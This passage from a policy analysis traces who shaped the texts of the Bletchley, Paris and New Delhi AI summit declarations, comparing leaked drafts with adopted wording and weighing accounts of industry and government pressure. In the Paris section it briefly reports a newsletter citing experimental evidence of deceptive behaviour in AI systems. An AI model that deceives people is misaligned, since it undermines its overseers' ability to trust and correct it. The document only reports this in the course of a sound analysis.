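This is a reasonable case for giving one meeting a narrow subject, but it does not address the signatories' complaint about who chose the subject, since most of the consultation came afterwards.

### Whether talk of catastrophe serves industry

Critics suggest that large companies could benefit in two ways. Attention to future disasters may distract governments from present harms, such as discrimination, for which companies might have to pay now. Strict safety rules could also keep out new competitors, the effect Stigler described.

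Economic research gives the second idea some support. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, because these models cost a great deal to train and very little to run. They warned that leading firms might use "strategic lobbying" to keep rivals out. They also wanted regulators to hold the leading developers to high safety standards, and thought that less competition might make firms more careful. Their analysis suggests a motive for lobbying but does not show that any company acted on it at Bletchley.

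Some company leaders liked the agenda. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said it would be a mistake to wait until "the eve of AGI" to discuss its risks, ITPro Today reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. PoliticsHome, writing in support of the summit, cited a warning about misuse of powerful systems that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given the US Senate. Company leaders thus supplied arguments for the focus on frontier AI, though they may have sincerely believed them.

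Companies' responses to proposed rules are more revealing. California's bill SB 1047 would have imposed documentation and review duties on the largest developers for a narrow class of advanced models. Large parts of the industry fought it hard, according to the AI Now Institute. This opposition counts against the idea that big companies wanted strict rules in order to burden rivals. It fits the idea of distraction better, because a summit on future risks constrains a company much less than a law does.

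Broader evidence about industry's arguments also suggests that catastrophe was not their main theme. Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of capture patterns in 100 articles about the summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. One of the two most common was what they call narrative capture, dominated by claims such as "regulation stifles innovation". However, these totals combine all four events, and that argument would naturally be common in coverage of a law.

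By 2026 parts of the industry were openly attacking people who warned of catastrophe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump called them "doomers". Roytburg (2025) covered a similar attack by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, on philanthropic funding for such warnings. Meta and OpenAI evidently did not think the warnings served them in 2026, though they may have thought so in 2023, when the warnings had led to meetings with prime ministers but very little law.

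In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making AGI the sole focus. It argues that the movements most concerned with the far future attract powerful supporters and outsized resources because their ideas suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. On this view, money could spread an idea widely without any company lobbying ministers to adopt it.

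### Researchers and their funders

People who worried about catastrophe had influence inside the government as well as access to it. Hogarth had published his warning before he became the taskforce's chair. Clifford, one of Sunak's two envoys for the summit, spoke that June at a London conference on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI. He encouraged listeners who cared about AI safety to join the government, because most people in policy did not know the arguments. Journalists found that donors linked to the movement had funded three of four organisations that the taskforce announced as partners.

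The government denied that effective altruism had shaped its policy, and a spokesperson said Clifford was not part of the core movement. It is also unclear whether officials became concerned because such people advised them or recruited them because they were already concerned. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies with the movement, said groups like his had lobbied the government for years. He doubted they had become better at it and thought the world had become worse. ChatGPT may therefore have done more than any adviser to make ministers listen.

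Donors had a more direct route in Washington, where Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (Bordelon, 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*). Bordelon thought this might push other worries aside and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. The Washington example shows how philanthropic influence could work, but it is not evidence about London.

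Financial ties make it hard to separate the researchers' influence from the companies'. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Jaan Tallinn had both invested in DeepMind and funded research on existential risk. The researchers' and companies' aims could still conflict. Open Philanthropy said many groups it funded supported strong regulation despite industry objections. The researchers' views also varied. Vipra, who warned about lobbying by leading AI firms, had a fellowship from the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the institutes that critics associate with the existential-risk movement.

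The most worried campaigners did not get what they wanted from the declaration. It mentions "catastrophic" harm once, does not use the word "existential", and does not discuss a pause. Safety groups themselves disagreed about a pause, so its absence is weak evidence about the influence of those that had never asked for one.

### Britain's diplomatic ambitions

Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, saw the summit as Sunak's attempt at global leadership. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, he gave Sunak credit for the attempt, even though critics disliked the narrow guest list and "doom-laden" focus. After the summit, Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, credited British officials with "a major diplomatic breakthrough".

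This ambition could also explain the summit's subject. Several international bodies were already working on bias, privacy and human rights, so another meeting on these would have attracted less attention. No other government had held a summit on frontier risks. Csernatoni says hosts of such events increasingly look for ways to distinguish their work. The organisers' wish to avoid duplication would also have favoured frontier risks, whether they cared more about efficiency or prestige.

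The government also wanted investment. Perrigo (2023) reports in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that, on the eve of the summit, Donelan told guests at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities. Her remark suggests that safety campaigners had not fully persuaded her, and it is consistent with a government that wanted to look serious about danger while attracting AI companies.

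Diplomatic ambition is the best-documented reason for holding the summit, since Sunak was claiming a leading role for Britain two weeks before he announced it. That ambition does not explain why he found warnings of catastrophe credible. Both researchers and company leaders had been giving such warnings that spring, and the public evidence does not show which group influenced him more.

### Yew and Judge's argument and the declaration's wording

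In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) give a more precise account of how safety work could help companies. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. A company avoids a law when it designs its technology to fall outside the rules, for example by encrypting personal data and then arguing that privacy law no longer applies. It changes the law by influencing legislators, usually through lobbying. Yew and Judge extend this distinction by arguing that safety techniques can also change the law.

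Their main example is evaluation, the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Companies promise to add certain safeguards if a test finds a certain ability. They present the tests as rigorous enough for this, which makes voluntary promises look sufficient. They also describe the science of testing as "nascent", which makes binding law look premature. In 2024, for instance, Amodei cited the immaturity of the science as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early" in California. Governments and universities then fund more research on testing, and their involvement gives the voluntary system more credibility.

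This argument could hold even if the tests are useful and the companies are sincere. Yew and Judge do not discuss the Bletchley Declaration, but if companies had used safety work this way before the summit, the declaration should contain certain kinds of wording.

| What one would expect | Wording that fits | Wording that does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Research comes before rules | Models' capabilities "are not fully understood"; understanding the risks is "especially urgent" | "Regulation" is among the matters that need attention |
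| States accept few duties | Countries "should consider" a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach | States plan "risk-based policies across our countries" |
| Developers do the testing | Developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including evaluations | States plan to develop "public sector capability" |

The match is fairly close, especially on the duties of states. Governments "resolve" to act four times in the declaration, each time promising to cooperate, support research or keep talking, but never to pass a law. They also treat the two kinds of harm differently. They call action on everyday issues such as fairness and privacy a matter of "necessity and urgency", but the agenda they set out covers only frontier risks.

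The declaration's wording is compatible with Yew and Judge's argument but supports it only slightly. Almost any text that both the United States and China could sign in 2023 would have been weak on duties. The phrase "pro-innovation" has an obvious source in the British government's own white paper, which came out before Sunak met the three company heads. Companies may have lobbied over the white paper too, but that would be a claim about British policy and would need its own evidence.

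Companies took part openly in a second text from Bletchley, which makes it a useful comparison with the declaration. On 2 November, the leaders of ten governments and the EU issued a statement on safety testing jointly with ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that governments accepted "a responsibility for the overall framework for AI in their countries" and an increasing role in seeing that external evaluations take place. They went further on testing here than in the declaration. This suggests that company involvement does not always weaken a text, although governments may also have agreed on more because they were a smaller, like-minded group.

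### Pressure from other governments

The summit's scope seems to have widened shortly before it began. Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's executive director, told Perrigo that early signs had suggested an almost exclusive focus on distant harms, but that nearer-term risks had entered the discussion late. She welcomed this, though she thought industry had captured the wider debate. The open letter probably did not cause the change, because governments released the declaration only two days after it. The signatories may have made the same points privately beforehand.

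The United States is a more likely cause. Vice President Kamala Harris said part of the American role in the meetings had been to require "appreciation for the full spectrum of risk". This is a rare case of a senior politician describing government pressure on a summit's content. However, she had a reason to claim credit and did not identify any wording her government had changed. Other governments may also have wanted the declaration to cover everyday harms.

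The main diplomatic dispute was over whether to invite China. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, publicly urged him to withdraw the invitation. She was then an MP without a government post, so this was domestic lobbying. Sunak argued that a serious strategy had to include all the leading AI powers. He seems to have survived the controversy, according to Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, which notes that Elon Musk called China's involvement "essential". There is no good public evidence that allied governments pressed Britain to exclude China.

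China signed the declaration but was not part of the next day's statement on testing, in which governments spoke of working with others that had "aligned interests". Britain may have kept China out of the more sensitive discussion to satisfy its allies. But India, Brazil and many other signatories were also missing from the statement, so China's absence alone does not show that anyone objected to including it. China's presence at the summit may also have affected the declaration, which mentions human rights but not democracy. Only earlier drafts could show whether someone removed the word.

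### How well the accounts are supported

Several claims about Bletchley depend on very few people.

| Claim | Who made it | Possible interest | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak raised the risks himself in May | Two unnamed people, to TIME | Officials would want him to look independent; companies would not want to look like lobbyists | The joint statement confirms the subject, but not who raised it |
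| Industry had captured the debate | Kak and the letter's signatories | They wanted more attention to present harms | Records of access, which do not show influence |
| The scope widened late | Kak, to Perrigo | None obvious, since it weakened her own criticism | The declaration covers everyday harms; the September objectives do not mention them |
| The United States insisted on a wider view of risk | Harris | Credit for her government | The same difference between the objectives and the declaration |

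There are also fewer independent sources than the number of quotations suggests. Billy Perrigo wrote both TIME articles in the table. The AI Now Institute signed the open letter, so Kak's criticism and the letter partly represent the same view. Clifford, his fellow envoy Black and the officials who worked for them are best placed to explain the choice of agenda.

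## Drafts and final text compared: Paris 2025

Outsiders can compare the Paris statement with two earlier versions, whereas no draft of the Bletchley Declaration is public. The AI policy newsletter Transformer obtained a complete draft dated 30 January 2025 from several sources and published it in the article *Leaked*. The Council of the EU sent another version to member states on 7 February. The French presidency released the adopted text on 11 February, the summit's second day.

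The three versions are nearly identical. The six priorities match word for word, as does the paragraph on safety. Even a misprint in the sentence about jobs ("though the creation of network of Observatories") survived from the leaked draft to the adopted text. The only differences of substance are these:

| Passage | Leaked draft, 30 January | Council version, 7 February | Adopted text, 11 February |
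|---|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | "XX" | "XX" | "Over 100" |
| Limit to civil uses of AI | No footnote | Footnote | Footnote |
| Founding members of the public-interest AI platform | Not named | Not named | Footnote naming nine countries |
| "Multistakeholder dialogues" | No footnote | No footnote | Footnote: "in line with" a UN process on internet policy |
| Talks on AI governance elsewhere | Governments "take notes" of them | Governments have "worked towards a mapping" of the field | As in the leaked draft |

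The missing footnotes in the first column are weak evidence, because people who copy a text often drop its footnotes. The copy of the adopted text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) also has none, so it omits the note that the statement excludes military AI. Copies vary in punctuation too. Digital Watch has a comma after "avoiding market concentration", but the French presidency's text has none between that phrase and "driving industrial recovery", so it can be read to mean that market concentration drives the recovery.

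### Where the Council version fits

The Council version falls between the other two by date, but neither of them contains its "mapping" sentence. That sentence probably refers to the map of the field that Singh and Verdier described as the work of the summit's governance working group.

European officials may have asked for the "mapping" sentence. They discussed a draft by video on 31 January, the day after the date on the leaked draft, and the Council of the EU recorded that the Commission had revised the final version in response to feedback. If they did ask for it, the French organisers must have restored the old sentence before the summit, reversing the member states' change within a week.

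It is also possible that the organisers' own copy never contained the new sentence and that the Commission was circulating a separate version. A small mistake shared by the leaked draft and the adopted text makes this somewhat more likely. Both have "take notes of" instead of the usual diplomatic phrase "take note of". Someone evidently copied the sentence rather than rewriting it, which would have happened automatically if it had never left the French file. The Council version therefore has a later date than the leaked draft, but its wording probably developed in parallel. The "mapping" sentence could even be a leftover from before 30 January.

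The footnote on civil uses may be a late addition. The Council's secretariat described its document of 7 February as containing "a minor update in the title" compared with the version of 4 February. The title's wording is the same as in the leaked draft, but the footnote is attached to the title's first word. If the footnote was the update, it entered the EU's copy after the member states had voted on the earlier version. The secretariat may instead have corrected the lowercase "i" in "intelligence" on the cover note of 4 February.

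The secretariat extended the 6 February voting deadline twice. The first extension was to 5 p.m., according to the Council of the EU's *Schriftliches Verfahren zur Billigung der Erklärung* (2025), and the second was to noon the next day. Voting ended at 7.09 p.m. on 6 February. The extensions could mean that a government had doubts about the text, or merely that an official was waiting for clearance.

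The EU thus finished approving the statement four days before the summit opened. That made later changes awkward but did not prevent them. The adopted text contains one sentence and two footnotes that do not appear in either of the two Council of the EU versions (4 and 7 February) listed in the Austrian parliament's register of EU documents.

One of those footnotes may reflect government pressure. When it voted, Italy reserved its position on joining the public-interest AI platform. Five days later the adopted text named the platform's founding members: Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. The list made clear that Italy had endorsed the statement without joining the platform. But the organisers had reason to name the founders anyway once they had signed up, and Italy had not publicly asked for a list.

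### Traces of earlier drafts

The drafts that national officials discussed on 14 and 21 January are not public, but the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025) appears to preserve part of an older text. The pledge is a set of promises for companies to sign, on matters such as consulting workers about AI. It opens by quoting the declaration "adopted on 11 February 2025", but much of the quoted wording is in neither the adopted text nor the leaked draft. The pledge's file name ends in "310125", apparently for 31 January 2025, so its drafters probably quoted the version they had and expected the wording to be kept.

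In the older, quoted version, governments had launched actions "to protect human rights, fundamental freedoms and the environment", promote social justice and ensure "equitable access to the benefits of AI for all people". The corresponding sentence of the leaked draft omits these aims. In it, governments launch actions only to advance the public interest and "bridge" digital divides, whereas the older version aimed to "close all" of them.

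The final statement dropped social justice. It kept human rights and the environment, but as topics for discussion, whereas the draft had made them purposes of the governments' actions. Governments still wanted AI to be "human rights based", and they listed the protection of human rights among the questions for "a global reflection". They also promised to promote an international discussion on AI and the environment.

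The ministry may have quoted a rival draft instead of an earlier one, but news reports from the time also describe cuts. On 4 February, Hersey (2025) reported in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* that the organisers had "again" scaled back their ambitions on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance. The word "again" implies at least two rounds of cuts. Hersey also found that the UN had become more prominent and the OECD less so. The passages on human rights, jobs and the environment are the same in the leaked draft and the adopted text, so any cuts to them probably came before 30 January.

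The public record does not show who asked for these cuts. The new American administration, which took office on 20 January, may have. American pressure is a plausible cause if the fuller wording was still in the draft of 21 January and had gone by the 30th, but less so if it had gone by the 21st, because the administration would have had only about a day to act. Someone cutting the text to please President Trump would probably also have removed "Inclusive" and "Sustainable" from the title. Other governments or a company may have objected to the language on rights, or an editor may have wanted a shorter opening.

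Some of the missing papers are in official files. The Austrian Parliament's *Draft Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a register entry that gives the title of a draft dated 31 January but not its text. Another entry lists the comments Austria sent to the Council of the EU working party that day, which might show whether a member state asked for the "mapping" sentence. A researcher would need the two earlier drafts and the comments on them to explain the cuts to the opening.

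### The American refusal

According to Stieffatre's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*, the United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign. All the explanations are therefore second-hand, and they differ.

The most familiar explanation for the American refusal to sign is that the Trump administration disliked the words "inclusive" and "sustainable". The week before the summit, Transformer wrote that the draft's focus on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability made American officials unlikely to sign. Afterwards, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described language on diversity and inclusivity as a "widely speculated" part of the reason. Transformer correctly predicted the refusal, but that does not prove that the wording caused it.

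The Financial Times had a better-placed source, an official who was present for the talks on the text, according to the copy of its report in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. The official said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. The newspaper pointed to the priority of "reinforcing international cooperation to promote coordination in international governance". But the official worked for a country that signed, and so may not have known what the US government had told its diplomats.

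The Times, as relayed by RUSI, reported a broader set of American demands that ruled out any mention of existential risk, the environment or the UN. Apart from existential risk, these overlap with the other accounts, since the UN is the main multilateral body and the environment is a large part of what "sustainable" means. The leaked draft did not mention existential risk, so by then the Americans had nothing to remove on that subject.

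On the day the US and UK refused to sign the statement, which China signed, Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety. He said too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. He also warned governments against cheap technology from authoritarian states, saying that partnering with such suppliers "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", the German broadcaster DW reported.

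Vance's speech is good evidence of the administration's general outlook, but not of its objections to the Paris statement. The statement does not contain the word "regulation", and governments did not promise to restrict any company. Vance also did not reject all international rules. He called for regimes that would foster AI, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a softer position than Kratsios took in New Delhi a year later. Vance left before the closing address, in which Macron said he too wanted to cut red tape but that trustworthy AI needed regulation.

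### The British refusal

The British government had signed the declarations at both earlier summits and was slow to explain why it would not sign this one. Downing Street first said that it "hadn't been able to agree all parts" of the declaration, but did not say which ones, according to OODA Loop's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A spokesman later said that Britain agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance". He also said it did not sufficiently address national security "and the challenge AI poses to it", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*.

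The spokesman had complained that the text did too little, but a person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive". Both could be sincere if they had different passages in mind. The text contains so few duties that it is hard to find a restrictive passage, though the source may have been worried about how others might use it later.

Other British decisions give the official explanation some support. Britain joined the summit's coalition for sustainable AI, so it had no general objection to sustainability. It showed its interest in security by backing a separate statement on cybersecurity and, on 14 February, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. If the footnote on civil uses was added late, the text also became less suited to national security questions while Britain was deciding whether to sign.

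Many observers suspected that Britain was following the United States. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* cited reports that Britain would not sign the declaration after the Americans raised concerns about the wording. Once the American objections were public, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Politico that Britain "was in negotiations", according to City AM. The government confirmed its refusal soon after Vance's speech. Asked whether Britain had followed the United States, the prime minister's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position".

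That denial is hard to take literally, since newspapers were already reporting the American position. It may have meant only that Washington had not formally notified London. Kyle's remark shows that Britain was still discussing the text at a late stage, but not what Britain asked for or whether it would have signed if the Americans had.

Commentators disagreed about whether Britain's refusal to sign was linked to that of the United States. According to the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, John Tasioulas thought it reflected both strategic alignment with Washington and an existing British preference for less precautionary rules than the EU's. CSIS concluded that the two countries had refused "for very different reasons". Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that Britain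 should "strongly consider" declining if the United States did. There is no sign that ministers acted on his advice.

International Intrigue's newsletter article *Paris AI Summit hangs in the balance* repeated, as gossip, a claim among delegates that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had stayed away because a leaked draft exposed the split between Washington and Europe. Starmer cited domestic priorities for his absence.

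The volume of coverage makes these explanations look better supported than they are. The BBC, DW, City AM and CSIS all relied on the same British statement. The other main evidence is two anonymous sources in the Financial Times, Kyle's remark to Politico and the report in The Times. A link between the refusals is likely given this evidence and the fact that Britain, an ally that had signed twice before, declined on the same day as the United States. But none of this shows that Washington pressed London to refuse. British ministers could have decided on their own not to sign a text their closest ally had rejected.

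Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, said that the UK's decision not to sign the statement undercut the country's reputation as a leader in AI (Full Fact, *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility*, 2025).

Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the Canadian government's list of Paris signatories. RUSI says that several Bletchley countries refused to sign, though a country can also be missing because it sent nobody with authority to endorse a text. The French presidency listed 58 countries but counted Estonia twice, while Canada's list has Estonia once and adds Cambodia.

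### What the refusals changed

The wording the Americans reportedly objected to did not change after 30 January. Counting the title, "inclusive" appears five times and "sustainable" six times in each of the two texts, the leaked draft and the adopted declaration. The declaration also kept the priority on international governance and the references to the UN and the environment. One of the late footnotes tied the "multistakeholder dialogues" to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process that began in 2003. If the Americans wanted less emphasis on the UN, that footnote moved the text away from their position.

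The British also failed to get the changes they wanted. The adopted text contains no passage on threats to national security, and its governance commitments are no more precise than those in the January draft.

As far as the public record shows, the prospect of two refusals did not change the disputed wording, and France lost two important signatures. France may have judged that it would lose more by reopening the text. The EU's member states had already voted, dozens of other governments were ready to sign, and removing "inclusive" would have meant renaming the statement. No public document shows whether France offered a compromise.

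The pressure may have had an effect even if the text did not change. Other governments may have wanted to restore the stronger language on human rights but given up because they hoped to keep American support. In that case, American objections would have prevented an addition. The organisers could also have made concessions before 30 January.

### Wording that outside groups welcomed

Several outside groups praised parts of the adopted text. All the wording they praised was already in the leaked draft, so any lobbying that produced it must have happened before 30 January.

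Publishers had wanted governments to mention copyright. Before the summit, the International Publishers Association and 37 other international organisations from the creative industries issued a joint call. In the association's *IPA statement following AI Summit*, its secretary general, José Borghino, welcomed the reference to intellectual property rights and asked for more, but did not credit the call for it. If the organisations first made their case in early February, they were too late to have produced the reference.

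In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders welcomed the declaration's mention of risks to "information integrity", a concept missing from the previous year's declaration. But it complained that governments had not committed to any concrete measures.

The case for influence is stronger on energy. Governments welcomed an observatory on AI's energy impact, to be run with the International Energy Agency. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, told Transformer that this matched recommendations his organisation had received during a consultation before the summit. Influence is more plausible here than it would be for a general call for respect or fairness, because the proposal was specific and its route is known. But the agency and the French government had their own reasons to want such an observatory,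 and Moës claimed only that the proposals matched.

One AI company, Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing AI models, signed the statement. The French presidency lists it as a signatory alongside the European consumer organisation BEUC, several research institutions and ALAI, an association of Latin American internet companies. None of them appear on the Canadian list.

Governments promised "solutions" with a focus on "open AI models", meaning models that others can download and adapt. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing such models, so it had good reason to like the text. This is the closest match in the statement between the wording and a particular company's interest. The match does not prove that the company influenced the text, because the French hosts also favoured open models. Hugging Face's signature shows that it approved of the result, but is not evidence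 that it helped write it.

### The thin passage on safety

The paragraph on safety has three sentences. Governments said that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity and working on transparency. They did not mention dangerous capabilities or loss of control, and they did not follow up on their promise in Seoul to work on risk thresholds.

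Safety campaigners were angry about the draft before the summit. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Bradley said the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or on testing by governments.

The paragraph is identical in all three versions, so nothing was deleted from it between drafts. The comparison therefore gives no support for blaming industry, although European companies were campaigning for lighter EU rules in the same week.

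The organisers' own views are enough to explain, without any lobbying, why the declaration contains little about catastrophic risks. Anne Bouverot, who led the AI Action Summit for France, had dismissed such risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them, Transformer reported. The newsletter disputed this, citing growing experimental evidence of deceptive behaviour in AI systems. The organisers used the same phrase in their press kit, which promised "a shift from science fiction to reality".

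Not all companies wanted less on safety. CSIS noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. TECH7's associations had publicly asked for thorough testing before release. These public positions do not support the claim that industry as a whole wanted this paragraph.

Lobbying may still have occurred earlier. Bouverot may have formed her view partly in conversation with companies, or the organisers may have dropped a stronger passage before 30 January. If a draft from early January mentioned risk thresholds, that would be a reason to look for a company's objection to them.

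Campaigners criticised the leaked draft in the week before the summit, but the final text kept its safety paragraph word for word. Transformer published the draft in the same week that the EU's member states, the largest group of signatories, voted to approve the text, so critics who first read it there had at most a few days before the vote.

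## Drafts and final text compared: New Delhi 2026

Governments had also settled the wording of the New Delhi Declaration before their leaders met. The revised draft that the Council of the EU sent to national officials on 10 February 2026 matches the declaration India released on 21 February almost word for word. The final version corrects "In complimentarily with" to "In complementarity with" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", changes "centered" to "centred" and adds a comma. The only other differences are in the list of endorsers. The draft had a blank for the number of countries and the placeholders "A", "B" and "C" for their names, while the official copy from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) omits the number and names the endorsers.

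The EU's part in the talks began about a month before that draft. On 15 January the European Commission notified member states that it intended to discuss a text with India, according to the Austrian Parliament's register entry *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). By 12 February the Council's secretariat was arranging a written vote, according to another of the Parliament's entries, *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), dated 13 February, contains the text for approval and still has the draft's mistakes.

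Anyone who changed the substance of the declaration therefore did so before 10 February, which makes late lobbying an unlikely cause of any of its wording. That day's draft is labelled "revised", so at least one earlier version existed, but none appears to be public. As a result, there is almost no record of the changes made in January, when most of the bargaining probably took place.

### Traces of an earlier text

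The most specific claims about the missing versions come from the consultancy DGA Group. Its *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reported that negotiators had renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons". It also noted that "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech at the summit, does not appear in the final text. The consultants thought that some provisions had been softened "under external pressure", but did not say whose pressure or how they knew.

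DGA Group was in a good position to hear about hidden pressure. During the summit, it co-hosted an evening event on AI safety for technology companies, financial institutions and policymakers, according to The Tribune's *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety*. But the firm also sells advice on how to "navigate and shape global policy", and stories of hidden pressure help it sell that advice.

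The documents confirm only part of the report. The declaration does not contain "inclusivity", "inclusive" or "inclusion", and CEPA's *AI Summitry* noted that it does not use "risk" or "safety" either. All these words were already missing from the text on 10 February. Neither of the Council's copies mentions an "AI Safety Commons".

The names of the summit's working groups are better evidence that someone removed the words deliberately. CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) shows that one group held an official event under the name "Safe & Trusted AI" in December 2025. Another group's theme was "Inclusion for Social Empowerment", according to AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to push global frameworks*. The declaration has a section for each of the seven groups, and five of the headings follow the groups' subjects closely. In the other two, the drafters replaced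 "safe" with "secure" and "inclusion" with "access", making the headings "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment".

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection by researchers at the New Delhi think tank Carnegie India, links to a document from the inclusion group with the file name "Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI". In the declaration's section on social empowerment, governments mention only an unnamed "voluntary and collaborative platform". If this is the same project, the drafters left out its name, which contains the word they seem to have been avoiding.

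| Earlier or alternative wording | Wording in the declaration | Who wanted the change | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe and Trusted AI" (working group, December 2025) | "Secure and Trusted AI" | Unknown | Strong for the change, weak for its cause |
| "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" (working group) | "Access for Social Empowerment" | Possibly the United States | Strong for the change, weak for its cause |
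| "Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI" (file name) | "a voluntary and collaborative platform" | Possibly the United States | Moderate, since these may be two projects |
| "AI Safety Commons" (reported by DGA Group) | "Trusted AI Commons" | Unnamed outsiders, according to DGA Group | Weak: one report and no document |
| "complimentarily", "fostering" and "centered" (10 February) | "complementarity", "foster" and "centred" | Probably a proofreader | Certain, but of no political interest |
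| "(number) countries" and "A, B, C" (10 February) | No number, and a list of endorsers | India | Certain |

Modi made inclusivity a theme of his speech more than a week after "inclusion" was dropped from the draft, so he evidently had no objection to the word. His officials probably left it out for the sake of another government. The United States is the obvious candidate, because several accounts attributed its refusal in Paris to the word "inclusive". But American diplomats may not have asked for the change. Indian officials knew what had happened in Paris and could have avoided the word as a precaution. The evidence would look the same in either case.

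The case for outside pressure is weaker for "safety", because some of the Indians involved had their own reasons to avoid it. Singh and Ravindran (2026) discussed the summit's attitude to safety four months later in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, had chaired the safe and trusted AI group. He thought that concentrating on safety, and especially on existential risk, would have been counterproductive in countries that hoped to use AI for basic health care and schooling. He also called trust the broader idea, since a system has to be safe and people have to see that it is. But his own group kept "safe" in its name, so Indian preferences do not fully explain the new heading. Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025, and Britain had replaced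 it with "security".

In the interview, Ravindran recalled that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia had all supported the "Trusted AI Commons" when his group proposed it. He did not mention an "AI Safety Commons". The project is an online repository of tools and tests, and these companies had little reason to fear it under either name. If negotiators did rename it, they changed little of its substance. According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, the project's framework still describes a collection of technical AI safety resources, including tools for auditing models and for testing them by simulated attack.

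Summaries of the declaration are a poor guide to what the drafters removed. Singh and her colleagues describe it as centred on "voluntary, inclusive, and ethical AI governance", but the words "inclusive", "ethical" and "governance" are not in the text. MeriTalk, an American trade publication, wrote that the declaration pointed to "sustainable" innovation, but that word is also absent. The writers may have expected the vocabulary of earlier summits.

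### Why nearly every initiative is "voluntary"

Ten initiatives appear in the declaration, counting the guidance note that accompanies the Trusted AI Commons. Governments call eight of them voluntary. The other two are "playbooks", which are manuals and would not be expected to bind anyone. Governments use "non-binding" less often, for the Trusted AI Commons, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI (which promotes access to computing power and other resources), and the summit's guidelines and principles in general.

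Indian officials used these labels because they expected a voluntary approach to encourage more countries to take part, particularly developing ones, according to NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision*. Ravindran's experience supports this expectation. His group's guidance note lists issues that a national AI policy should cover but does not prescribe what to do about them, and 22 countries endorsed it. He said almost none of them would have endorsed a prescriptive note.

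The approach also matched Indian policy. Ravindran had led the committee that wrote India's own AI guidelines, which rely partly on self-regulation and voluntary commitments, and his group's first draft borrowed principles from them. Brazil and Japan, which co-chaired the group, agreed from the start that regulation should not hold back the adoption of AI. On 1 January 2026, Lele and Pradhan (2026), two researchers at an Indian defence think tank, also recommended voluntary mechanisms in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*. They wanted these mechanisms to be "accountable", but governments did not include that condition in the declaration.

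Companies had no seats in Ravindran's group, which consisted of country representatives and international organisations. That makes direct company influence on its guidance note less likely, though his account of the companies' support for the Commons shows that they were in contact with the group. He was also defending his own work, so he had a reason to present the result as something governments wanted.

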